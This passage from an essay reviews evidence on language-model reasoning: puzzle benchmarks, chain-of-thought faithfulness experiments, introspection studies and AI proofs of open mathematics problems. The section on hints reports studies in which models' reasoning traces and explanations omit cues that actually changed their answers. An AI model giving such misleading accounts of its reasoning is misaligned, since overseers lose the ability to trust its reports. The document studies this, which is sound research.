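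Much of this dispute is about what reasoning requires. On Shea's account, a procedure that works for any content is still general even if it goes wrong once in a thousand moves, just as someone who slips in a long multiplication still knows how to multiply. For Nwadike and colleagues, reasoning requires a search that can continue for as long as the problem demands, so reliability over many steps matters more. On either view, the collapse is good evidence against trusting these models with a thousand unchecked steps.

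### Difficulty without length

Shojaee and colleagues' River Crossing puzzle is more informative about planning, because its solutions are short. Actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is also there. Lawsen pointed out that the puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, so the original paper had marked models wrong for not solving unsolvable puzzles. The revised version uses only puzzles with fewer than six pairs.

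The models still did poorly when those cases were removed. Most already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings, though Claude could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi. Errors that build up slowly can't easily explain that difference. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the web has fewer examples of the larger River Crossing puzzles, so the models saw fewer of them in training. This explanation fits the sceptical view that models do well mainly on problems resembling their training data.

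Dellibarda Varela and colleagues later found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with the solvable puzzles in which the boat holds two, including the one with three pairs. It also solved puzzles with up to 100 pairs when the boat held four, but these have a simple solution. One pair can stay in the boat and fetch the others a pair at a time, which takes 197 crossings for 100 pairs and never separates an actor from their agent. The model struggled with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where far fewer sequences of crossings work. So the number of moves is a poor measure of how much reasoning a puzzle needs.

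### Which system gets the credit

A later system solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. The system, described in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), breaks the task into single moves, gives each move to separate calls to a language model, and has the calls vote. Voting can make the system much more reliable than a single call. For example, if each call is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of three is wrong only about 0.03% of the time. Credit for the result belongs to the whole system and the people who divided up the task. The result shows that a system can complete a long task despite small errors if it can correct them, but it doesn't show that the model could make a million correct moves by itself.

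The same question arises with the ARC-AGI tests, which the ARC Prize Foundation runs to measure how well systems handle unfamiliar problems. The first version consists of puzzles with coloured grids, like those in ConceptARC, and is nearly solved. The foundation reported a score of 97.5% for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. In the third version, a system plays new games and has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. People can solve all of these games. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

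Language models' scores on the unfamiliar games rose within six months of the March result, so that result didn't show that they can't handle such games. The foundation keeps the test games semi-private, so the models probably hadn't simply memorised them. But Nwadike and colleagues distinguish having seen the test items from having practised the same type of task extensively. A person may need real reasoning to solve their fourth problem of a new type but no longer need it by their ten-thousandth. If developers trained their models on many similar games, practice could explain part of the rise.

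On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every developer's model, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context. The gap of 37 percentage points can't come from the model's weights, which were the same both times.

The 99.9% reflects the harness as well as the model. The 62.7% doesn't show that the model couldn't reason about the remaining games, because it solved nearly all of them once it had better support for keeping track of what had happened. People who do long calculations on paper get credit for their reasoning, and a model that manages its own notes may deserve the same, depending on whether the harness only stores and returns information or also does some of the problem-solving. The foundation uses the 62.7% to compare models.

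## Reasoning: the steps and explanations a model writes

A reasoning trace is the most common kind of note a model makes for itself. People tend to read it as a record of how the model reached its answer, but that treats three separate questions as one. In the earlier example of the chain of hires, where the task is to name the person eight links above Ida, a model might write the eight names from Hal to Ada and answer "Ada".

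- *Validity*: are the steps correct, and do they support the answer? Anyone can check each name against the prompt.
- *Dependence*: does the answer depend on what the model wrote? A researcher can replace "Gus" with a name from another chain, let the model continue, and see whether it ends up with a different person.
- *Faithfulness*: do the steps report what the network computed? With enough layers, the network could have found Ada in one pass by doubling, and then written eight single steps because solutions in its training data look like that.

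If the network did use doubling, the trace would be valid, but the answer wouldn't depend on the trace, and the trace would misdescribe the computation. Nwadike and colleagues call a trace faithful if it reflects the information the model relied on, and they propose testing this by changing a step that should matter. Strictly, this tests whether the answer depends on the step. A step could pass the test without describing anything, since even meaningless text can affect what a model writes next.

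### Right answers with invalid steps

Ordinary traces are hard to check because they are long and loosely worded. For *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) therefore trained small models from scratch on iGSM, an artificial set of school maths problems in which a program can check every step. In one problem, each manatee has 18 ilea (parts of the gut), and each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than a manatee has ilea, which makes 21. Each manatee also has as many salivary glands as the marsh has manatees. The question is how many organs the marsh contains. Numbers wrap round to 0 after 22, so each manatee has 18 + 21 = 16 organs, and the marsh has 21 × 16 = 14.

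A valid trace has to compute each quantity from the right earlier ones. Suppose a step should add the number of glands to the number of ilea, but the trace adds the number of manatees instead. The sum is still correct because there are 21 glands and 21 manatees, but the step is invalid.

The main model was trained only on valid traces, for problems with up to 15 operations. On problems of that length, right answers and valid traces almost always went together. On the hardest test problems, with 23 operations, it answered 58% correctly, and 31.6% of those correct answers followed an invalid trace. More than half of these traces had no errors of form or arithmetic and were invalid only because they used the wrong quantities. Some of these correct answers must have been lucky, since a program that always answered 0 would be right about 15% of the time. At that rate, luck could account for up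 to about half of the correct answers that followed invalid traces.

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, found a similar gap with mazes. They trained models to write a log of the squares considered by A*, a standard search algorithm, and then the path through the maze. The share of correct paths with a valid log fell from 87.9% on mazes like those in training to 51.8% on the hardest ones. But those logs run to over 4,000 tokens, and a single illegal operation makes the whole log invalid, even though a log with one error could still have guided the model to the exit.

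Rewarding only the answer can widen the gap between correct answers and valid steps. When Valmeekam and colleagues further trained one of their models this way, its accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct paths with valid logs fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, by rewarding correct answers in the right format without assessing the steps, so the training did not directly favour valid steps over invalid ones that led to the same answer.

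Other signs of good reasoning can come from the training data. Earlier researchers noticed that models trained on iGSM computed only the quantities needed for the answer, and took this as evidence of planning. Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on valid traces with unnecessary steps, and it wrote unnecessary steps too. When they asked about a different quantity in the same problem, models still computed quantities that only the original question required.

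An invalid trace fails as an argument for the answer, but, as Puduppully and colleagues point out, the model may still have done useful reasoning internally.

### Changing the steps

*Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) sets out a good basic design for testing whether a model's answer depends on its trace. The researcher compares the model's direct answer with its answers after four kinds of text: its own trace, a correct trace supplied by the researcher, a trace with one small error, and irrelevant text of the same length. If irrelevant text helps as much as the model's own trace, the benefit comes from the extra computation. If a small error leads to the specific wrong answer it implies, the model is using the content of that step. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) treats content and extra computation as rival explanations of why traces help, and its subtitle favors content.

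A reasoning step may contribute to a model's answer even if altering the step leaves the answer unchanged. In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues found that models could give the same answer after their reasoning was paraphrased, shortened or corrupted. A model may be able to answer from the question alone, or it may recover the right result from another part of the trace. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) gives the second explanation for why its interventions on single steps revealed little. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) prevents this recovery by deleting everything after the corrupted step. This also removes the later work, so the fair comparison is with a correct trace cut at the same point.

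Some tests of dependence mostly measure copying. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026), models still reached 83% accuracy when the traces had no prose and their lines were in arbitrary order, but they needed the numbers and the stated answer. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, shows how much the stated answer can matter. Standard solutions to GSM8K problems end with a line such as "The answer is 24". When Garcia corrupted the last third of these solutions, the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B, a small open model, fell by 76 percentage points. When Garcia removed the answer line first, the same corruption lowered accuracy by only 4 points. Without this check, a researcher would have concluded that the important reasoning happens at the end.

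Garcia also gave models correct reasoning followed by a wrong final answer. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters followed the wrong answer in 63% to 100% of cases, a 14-billion-parameter model in 30%, and a 32-billion-parameter model in about 1%. The problem may be minor in larger models. The tests also measure how a model reads a finished solution, which may differ from how it uses steps as it writes them. When Garcia checked models as they wrote, they had settled on their final answer early in fewer than 5% of cases.

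### Training on irrelevant traces

Valmeekam and colleagues also changed the traces that models learn from. They swapped the A* logs among 500,000 mazes, so that each maze kept its own correct path but came with a log from an unrelated maze. Then they trained a new model, with about 380 million parameters, on this data. The table gives the percentage of test mazes solved by models trained on mazes from one generator, Wilson's algorithm.

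| Logs in training | Same generator | Mazes with long corridors | Cave-like mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Correct | 79.9 | 54.0 | 0.0 |
| Swapped | 83.3 | 52.6 | 11.7 |

The swapped-log model never wrote a valid log, yet it did about as well as the model trained on correct logs and far better than the one trained on paths alone. Among models trained on another kind of maze, the one trained on swapped logs solved 89.1%, while the one trained on correct logs solved 56.2%. In a smaller experiment, models trained on a mixture of correct and swapped logs were the least accurate, which suggested to the researchers that consistency matters more than meaning.

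This is strong evidence that a trace can improve a model's answers without being an argument for them. How the model uses the irrelevant log is less clear. The extra tokens may simply give it more positions to compute with, which can help when a problem breaks into parts that the network can handle in parallel. Valmeekam and colleagues speculate that the log works like an addition to the prompt that makes the right answer more probable.

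Valmeekam and colleagues report largely consistent results from fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, which bears on the objection that a small network trained on one puzzle is little evidence about a commercial model. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026) adds experiments in which pretrained Llama and Qwen models were trained on incorrect traces paired with correct answers. These models answered questions better than models trained on correct traces.

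Puduppully and colleagues, a team that overlaps with the maze researchers, found a more serious limit. They repeated the swap with iGSM, and the model trained on swapped traces still answered 81.7% of problems correctly at the lengths it was trained on. But that average depends heavily on short problems.

| Operations needed | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 19.9% |
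| 20 | 83.3% | 16.5% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 17.4% |

The swapped-trace model solved almost every problem with four operations or fewer, and 82% to 96% of those with five to seven. By 15 operations, it did little better than always answering 0. So irrelevant traces were enough for problems with a few steps, but the model needed relevant traces for longer ones.

Those traces didn't have to be valid. Another model, trained on traces with 10% scrambling, never wrote a trace that passed the checks, but it got 60.1% of the 23-operation problems right, about the same as the model trained on clean traces. With 30% scrambling, accuracy on those problems fell to 27.8%. A lightly scrambled trace may still contain most of the intermediate results, even if a strict checker rejects it.

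Kambhampati and colleagues conclude that people should stop treating traces as thoughts. They accept that some passages may make sense as reasoning, but think this may be an accident of imitating human text. They criticize DeepSeek's claim that its R1 model had an "aha moment", which was based on the word appearing in a trace. They argue that the model has no internal state that could change suddenly, and that the next pass differs only by one extra token. This argument seems hasty, because the activations at earlier positions remain available to later ones, so something could have changed in them before the model wrote "aha". But the word itself is very weak evidence of such a change.

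### Hints that models don't mention

A trace might also leave out something that affected the answer. The *hint experiment* tests this:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask it again with a cue that favours a particular wrong option, such as a remark that an expert chose it.
3. If the model switches to that option, check whether its trace mentions the cue.

Miles Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that reasoning traces could consistently omit a cue that had changed the model's answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues ran the same kind of test on reasoning models in 2025, and only a minority of the traces mentioned the cues the models had used. The other traces would have misled a reader about why the model chose its answer.

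Nwadike and colleagues cite a reply by Zaman and Srivastava (2025), who say that such tests confuse an incomplete trace with one that played no part in producing the answer. A hint may lead the model to write an argument for the hinted option, and that argument may then produce the answer. The answer would then depend on the trace, even though the trace never mentioned the hint. Zaman and Srivastava also found that models can look considerably more faithful when researchers sample more traces. Sampling more traces helps to show what a model can report, but a user normally sees only one.

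Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, studied explanations that models give after answering, with reasoning mode off. The cue was a sentence saying that a domain expert had concluded a certain wrong option was correct. Across 2,116 questions, the cue raised the rate at which three small models chose that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked why, the models credited the expert in only 0.4%, 1.8% and 6.4% of their explanations. The prompt "Why did you choose (X)? Because" also invites arguments for X, as it might from a person, and the explanations stopped after 48 tokens. A longer and more open question might have produced more mentions of the expert.

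An explanation that omits the expert might come from a computation that never used the cue, or from one that used the cue without naming it. Eftekharizadeh looked for evidence of use inside the models, with a control for each method:

- *Finding the components that matter.* The control was a random set of components of the same type from the same layers. The effect was too small to distinguish the two.
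- *Copying activations from the answering run into the explaining run.* This moved the predictions for the explanation by 0.194. Copying from a run with a different cue moved them by 0.189, so nearly all of the effect came from the copying itself.
- *Removing a direction that encodes the cue.* Probes could recover which option the expert had named almost perfectly. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing the corresponding direction had a small effect on the explanation, clearly larger than that of a random direction with similar geometry. But a direction found by the same procedure with scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect.

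The scrambled labels serve much the same purpose as Hewitt and Liang's control tasks do for probes. Without the scrambled labels, the last test would have looked like a success.

A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed the study's test on one measure, but the edit along the cue's direction was about 3 to 12 times as large as the control edits. That difference in size alone could explain the result. Eftekharizadeh concludes that causal use of the cue is "not established". This doesn't show that the explanations ignore the cue, because the main test edited only one direction at one position, and the model could still draw on the sentence about the expert in the prompt.

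### When a self-report is genuine

A model's account of itself can be true by luck. It can also be true because the training text describes how people usually solve such problems, though a model may well add numbers one way and describe another. Jack Lindsey proposed four criteria for genuine introspection, which Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, adopt:

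- *Accuracy*: the report is true.
- *Grounding*: the report depends causally on the state it describes, so a different state would have led to a different report.
- *Internality*: the influence runs inside the network. A model that works out its state by reading its own earlier output is doing what an outside observer could do.
- *Metacognitive representation*: the model represents the state itself, as opposed to translating it directly into words.

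Zou and colleagues gave three open models a prompt with ten labelled tokens. In some runs they added a vector for a concept to the activations at one of these tokens, without changing the text. The model had to name the token where the vector was added or answer "none". The researchers scored only the first token of the answer, so the model couldn't get clues from its own writing.

| Model | Named the right token | Answered "none" when nothing had changed |
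|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 66.0% | 87.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5% | 89.4% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 44.3% | 62.8% |

Guessing among the ten tokens would give 10%. The models scored below chance with vectors of the same size in random directions, so they weren't just reacting to the size of the disturbance. Zou and colleagues also found a few attention heads that help select which token the model names. When the researchers redirected those heads to another token, the models tended to name that token.

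This is good evidence of grounding and internality for one kind of report, but accuracy varied a lot with the labels. When the labels were digits in random order, LLaMA correctly answered "none" in only 13% of the unaltered runs. The researchers also selected the 300 concepts that the models had located best in earlier trials, so the scores would probably be lower for concepts in general.

The last criterion is the most disputed. Singh and colleagues argue that such results are consistent with general anomaly detection, and they want evidence of a separate process about the model's own states. Zou and colleagues answer that a model that detects a change inside itself is introspecting if its report meets the criteria. Even if Zou and colleagues are right, detecting a vector that a researcher inserted is very different from reporting the steps of one's own reasoning.

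### The case for using traces as evidence

In a hint experiment, the cue can affect the answer in a single pass, so the model doesn't need to write it down. But if a problem needs more sequential steps than one pass allows, and the model hasn't memorised the answer, the text must carry intermediate results forward, as in He and colleagues' shuffling experiments. The failure of swapped traces on long iGSM problems also suggests this. A trace can therefore be a poor guide to why a model preferred one option and still be essential to a long calculation. However, the intermediate results only have to be in a form the model can use, so a reader may misunderstand them.

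Nwadike and colleagues want researchers to evaluate traces directly. They compare a model without a visible trace to Stephen Hawking without his speech device, who could still have reasoned but couldn't have shown his steps. They regard validity as the best support for claims about reasoning ability, and recommend mechanical checks such as verifying arithmetic or replaying a model's tool use. They treat faithfulness as something to measure and improve through training. They also argue that outsiders can't see the activations of most leading models, which makes traces the practical alternative. But Kambhampati and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't show their models' raw traces either, and a summary can't support the same tests.

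Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) put direct evaluation into practice with 21 kinds of grid puzzle. Their software splits a trace into single claims, such as "the cell at row 3 and column 4 is 9", and checks each against a working copy of the puzzle. It then uses a language model to link each claim to the earlier claims it follows from. The result is a graph, which the researchers summarise with an efficiency score:

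$$\eta = \frac{\ln |V| - H}{\ln |V| - \ln |C^*|}$$

Here $|V|$ is the number of claims in the trace, $|C^*|$ is the number needed to state the solution, and $H$ measures how widely the argument spreads over the claims. If it spreads evenly over all of them, $H = \ln |V|$ and the score is 0. If a trace makes 200 claims, the solution needs 16, and $H = \ln 80$, the value for an argument spread evenly over 80 claims, the score is about 0.36.

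Berdoz and colleagues found that more efficient traces contained a higher share of correct claims, and their first mistake came later. Efficiency was not significantly related to length, though a larger share of the claims in longer traces were checks. Two traces by the same model could both solve a puzzle, one directly and the other after many digressions, so the graphs provide information that accuracy alone does not. But the graphs describe only the written argument and don't show whether the network followed it.

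A reader's impression can't replace such checks. Kambhampati and colleagues report that showing people a trace or its summary made them more likely to accept an answer, whether right or wrong.

### What a trace can show on each account of reasoning

A single trace is weak evidence of reasoning in Shea's sense, because the model may be imitating a familiar solution instead of applying a general procedure. The evidence would be much stronger if the steps stayed valid when the content changed, and if the answer changed as it should when someone altered a step. The trace doesn't also have to describe a hidden process, because steps whose results the model uses later are part of the computation. The same evidence would satisfy the working definition of reasoning.

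Nwadike and colleagues also require a search that adapts to its intermediate results, and the length of a trace doesn't show that. In the maze study, one model solved only 5 of 100 grids that had no maze at all between start and goal. It often wrote extremely long traces for these grids, many of which exceeded its 32,000-token limit.

Buckner's lower bound doesn't require written steps, so a bad trace is little evidence against reasoning in his sense. The model trained on swapped logs solved 85% of mazes from a generator that wasn't used in its training, so it had some method of finding paths, one its logs didn't describe.

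The sentences in a trace don't show that the network has the sentence-like internal states that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum require. Boghossian's taking condition is even harder to meet. Writing "therefore" between premises and conclusion isn't enough, because the model could have learned to do that from human arguments in its training text. The trace would have to report what the model took as its reason, and there is currently much weaker evidence that traces do this faithfully than that answers can depend on the written steps.

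## Reasoning: problems nobody had solved before

A mathematical proof is also a series of written steps, but if it settles a question nobody had settled before, a model can't simply have copied it from published text. Contamination is therefore less of a worry with open problems, as long as nobody has published a solution.

Paul Erdős (1913–1996), one of the most prolific mathematicians of the twentieth century, posed hundreds of such problems. One that dates from 1931 is about sets of whole numbers in which every possible selection has a different total. Powers of two, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, always have this property. So do 3, 5, 6 and 7, and their largest number is smaller. If $N$ is the largest of $n$ such numbers, Erdős asked whether there is a fixed fraction $c$, greater than zero, such that every set of this kind satisfies

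$$N \ge c \times 2^n$$

The ratio of $N$ to $2^n$ is 0.5 for the set 1, 2, 4, 8 and about 0.44 for the set 3, 5, 6, 7. Mathematicians had reduced it to about 0.22 with larger sets. In 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proved that the ratio can be as close to zero as you like, so the answer is no. Adamczewski and Bloom describe this problem in *FrontierMath Erdős* as probably the oldest of Erdős's problems that was still open.

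A long valid proof is good evidence that whatever produced it can build a chain of steps that depend on one another. One bad step can invalidate the whole proof, so a lucky guess is less likely to succeed than on a multiple-choice test. It's less clear how much of the chain the model had to build itself.

### Other explanations of a success

A problem may count as open only because nobody has noticed that it was already solved. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, says that many of the ones that AI systems have solved were obscure and needed only straightforward changes to well-known techniques. Such problems are the most likely to have a forgotten solution.

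A new solution may be built from known parts. In October 2026 OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically well defined. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the proof builds on techniques Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten thinks that ten mathematicians like Balaban would have completed the proof by the 1990s. This counts against the proof's originality more than against the model's reasoning, since mathematicians often combine known methods, and making them fit together takes reasoning. But the model has fewer steps left to work out when a published argument already comes close to the solution.

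People may also have supplied some of the steps. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers thin out. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem, and Claude then supplied key steps. He admits he isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out. Only those parts are evidence about Claude's reasoning.

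Finally, developers choose which successes to announce. If they publish 400 solutions, readers can't tell whether the model tried 400 problems or 4,000. This matters less than it would for a multiple-choice test, because guessing is unlikely to produce a long valid proof, even over many attempts. A selected success still shows that a system can sometimes solve such problems, but not how often.

### FrontierMath Erdős

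The research organisation Epoch AI built a test to answer that question. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the Erdős problems still open in August 2026, taking only those whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person found it. The models had to prove or disprove each one in *Lean*, a programming language that lets software check every step of a proof. They had one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and no internet access or human help.

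Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets, and it solved five across all attempts. Those attempts cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the main run.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
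|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (different totals) | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

After a brief look at the repeated successes, Adamczewski and Bloom think the six disproofs of problem 74 use three distinct arguments. If they are right, this is evidence against recitation, because a model repeating a half-remembered text would more likely produce the same argument each time. The agent could also test its drafts in Lean and revise them, which is close to the adaptive search that Nwadike and colleagues require for reasoning. As with the Tower of Hanoi, though, the success should be credited to the model together with its tools.

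Epoch made 172 attempts on 56 of the other problems, and none succeeded. These failures are harder to interpret, because a model might find an argument and still be unable to write it in Lean. An OpenAI model's earlier solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages in English but 1.2 million lines of code in Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep result that nobody had yet put into Lean.

The low scores also went out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that someone had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, with many of the solutions coming in a large release by OpenAI.

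### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI published that release on 6 October 2026. It contained 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. Most of the results came from one fixed procedure and on average took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

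Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives a rough success rate of about 9%. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says that OpenAI published the results it judged significant enough, so it may have left out some correct solutions. Some of the published ones may also be wrong.

About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). People have to check the written arguments for the rest, and they soon found mistakes. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated one manuscript's argument and a construction that two others relied on. None of the three had a Lean proof, according to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*. OpenAI later corrected other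 manuscripts in which errors had invalidated the conclusions.

Infobae collects the views of several independent mathematicians. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some texts AI slop, while Michael Douglas of Harvard said the release began a new era for mathematics. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems.

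These judgements are compatible, because a badly written proof can be correct and a proof with an error can contain a good idea. But an unformalised proof is only weak evidence that the model solved the problem until someone has checked it.

### What a Lean proof establishes

When Lean accepts a proof, the theorem follows from Lean's axioms, unless the checker has a bug. Readers don't have to trust the author or even understand the argument. This makes Lean especially useful for proofs by language models, which can be long and persuasive but wrong.

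People still have to check that the theorem in the Lean file is the one they care about. Five outside physicists did this for OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof and said on 10 November that they were satisfied. A blog post, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, objects that the official problem explicitly excludes this kind of existence proof unless it also establishes further properties of the theory. Lean can't settle this dispute, because it is about what the official problem requires.

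A Lean proof may also differ from the written proof that comes with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a simple example. Take the claim that

$$x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 \ge 0 \quad \text{for } x \ge -1$$

The claim is true, but they gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof of it, which factorises the left side as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$. At $x = 0$ this product is −1, while the left side is 1. When they asked Astra to write the argument in Lean, it instead used the correct factorisation, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, and Lean accepted the proof. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted it might think the original argument was sound.

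A Lean proof also doesn't show how anyone found it. The code is the same whether the model worked out the key idea, found it in a paper or got it from a user. In the terms used for reasoning traces, Lean establishes the validity of the formal steps, but not whether they match the process that produced them.

### The Navier–Stokes claim

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for settling whether a smooth flow can break down, one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that it can. In the proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid that starts at rest, and the fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time.

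OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives an unusually detailed account of how its system found the proof. The successful group ran about 10,000 agents at once, and the work took about 88 hours. Staff assigned different versions of the problem to different groups. When some agents solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, staff moved more agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They also used another AI tool to collect useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The agents seem to have done the mathematics, but people decided where to direct the effort, so the result doesn't show that the system would have found the proof unaided.

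Bastounis and colleagues compared the written proof with the Lean version and found that the two don't match. For example, the written proof needs four extra derivatives of a function to control one quantity, whereas the Lean proof needs five. Another estimate differs in content and argument. The researchers make no claim about whether the written proof is correct, and they accept that the Lean code proves its theorem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports OpenAI's reply that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs.

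So there is good reason to believe the theorem, but the written proof still needs ordinary peer review. On 20 November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a paper claiming a stronger result, that a flow can break down with no outside force. Five days later, they hadn't released a numerical certificate that their proof depends on.

### Disputes over other people's ideas

Alpöge and Buckmaster had been working on related equations before OpenAI's announcement. Scientific American reports that Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took on Navier–Stokes after learning that the pair were using a particular method on a related problem. According to Infobae, the two also alleged that the company accessed their data and used their ideas.

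OpenAI denies this. It says that it began after hearing a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved, and that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public. It also says that its proofs differ significantly from theirs, and that its Euler result concerns a fluid with no outside force, while theirs includes one. But it says it can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, though it thinks this is unlikely.

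Nobody outside the company can currently settle this. The concession still matters, because it means a problem can be open in the published literature while parts of a solution are in the training data. Mathematicians now work out their ideas in conversations with chatbots, so a search of published papers can't completely exclude contamination.

In an earlier case, OpenAI announced *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* in August 2026 and said the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Scientific American reports that, according to experts, two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. This means the model had less to work out than the announcement suggested, though it doesn't mean the results were already known.

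### Research questions without a proof checker

An Erdős problem poses a precise question, and a model can use Lean to check whether it has an answer, but most research has neither advantage. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished AI papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

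Two cases, with a model that Anthropic has since replaced, are little evidence of how often current agents would fail. They are still a useful contrast to the mathematical results. A research project requires a lot of technical reasoning, but also judgment about which experiments would answer the question and what their results mean. Adamczewski and Bloom make a similar point about their own test, which measures whether a model can solve problems but not whether it can find good ones.

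### Records that would strengthen the evidence

In a 2026 lecture, the mathematician Terence Tao complained that most of the evidence about AI and research mathematics hadn't been gathered under controlled conditions. Developers could make their claims much easier to assess by publishing:

- *All attempts*, including failures, on a list of problems fixed in advance. Epoch did this for its main run. OpenAI gave a total for its October release, but Sutherland wants it to name the thousands of problems its model failed to solve.
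- *All prompts and other human input*, with full transcripts. These would show who suggested an approach and when. According to International Business Times, OpenAI didn't publish the prompts for the October results.
- *A literature search* by specialists, covering the main ideas as well as the final theorem. This takes time, and Adamczewski and Bloom say that mathematicians have yet to properly digest the five solutions from their own study.
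- *The model's training cutoff and sources*, including any use of private conversations. The latest known cutoff of any model Epoch has tested is June 2026, before anyone had published a solution to any of its 68 problems.

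## Tracing the computation behind an answer

Since even a valid proof doesn't reveal how a model found it, researchers also try to trace the computation itself.

A *circuit* is a part of a network that carries out a computation researchers can identify. For example, suppose a story introduces Ada Quill, and "Ada" appears again later. An attention head in an early layer has marked "Quill" as the token that came after "Ada". At the second "Ada", a head in a later layer uses that mark to find "Quill" and makes it more probable as the next token. Researchers call the later head an *induction head*. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) points out that this procedure also works for random sequences of tokens.

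Researchers usually propose such a computation after studying the network's weights or which tokens each head attends to. They then predict what will happen if they change one part, and test the prediction by changing it. If the account above is right, switching off the early head should stop the model from completing "Ada" with "Quill", but the model should still complete "Marie" with "Curie" from memory.

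### Addition on a circle

One of the most complete examples is a small network that learned *modular addition*, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. With a modulus of 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112, so 55 + 71 = 126 becomes 13. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. Each number was just an arbitrary token to the network, and nobody gave it the rule. They then worked out its method from its weights and activations:

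1. The network turns each number $a$ into the cosine and sine of the angle $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/113$ and $k$ is a whole number. This places the number on a circle. With $k = 1$, 55 lies at about 175° and 71 at about 226°.
2. It combines these values into the cosine and sine of $w(a+b)$, which amounts to turning through one angle and then the other. Here that gives 401°, which is the same position as 41°.
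3. It scores every possible answer $c$ by computing $\cos(w(a+b-c))$. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is right. The number 13 also lies at 41°.

The second step uses a standard formula from trigonometry, and a similar one for the sine:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

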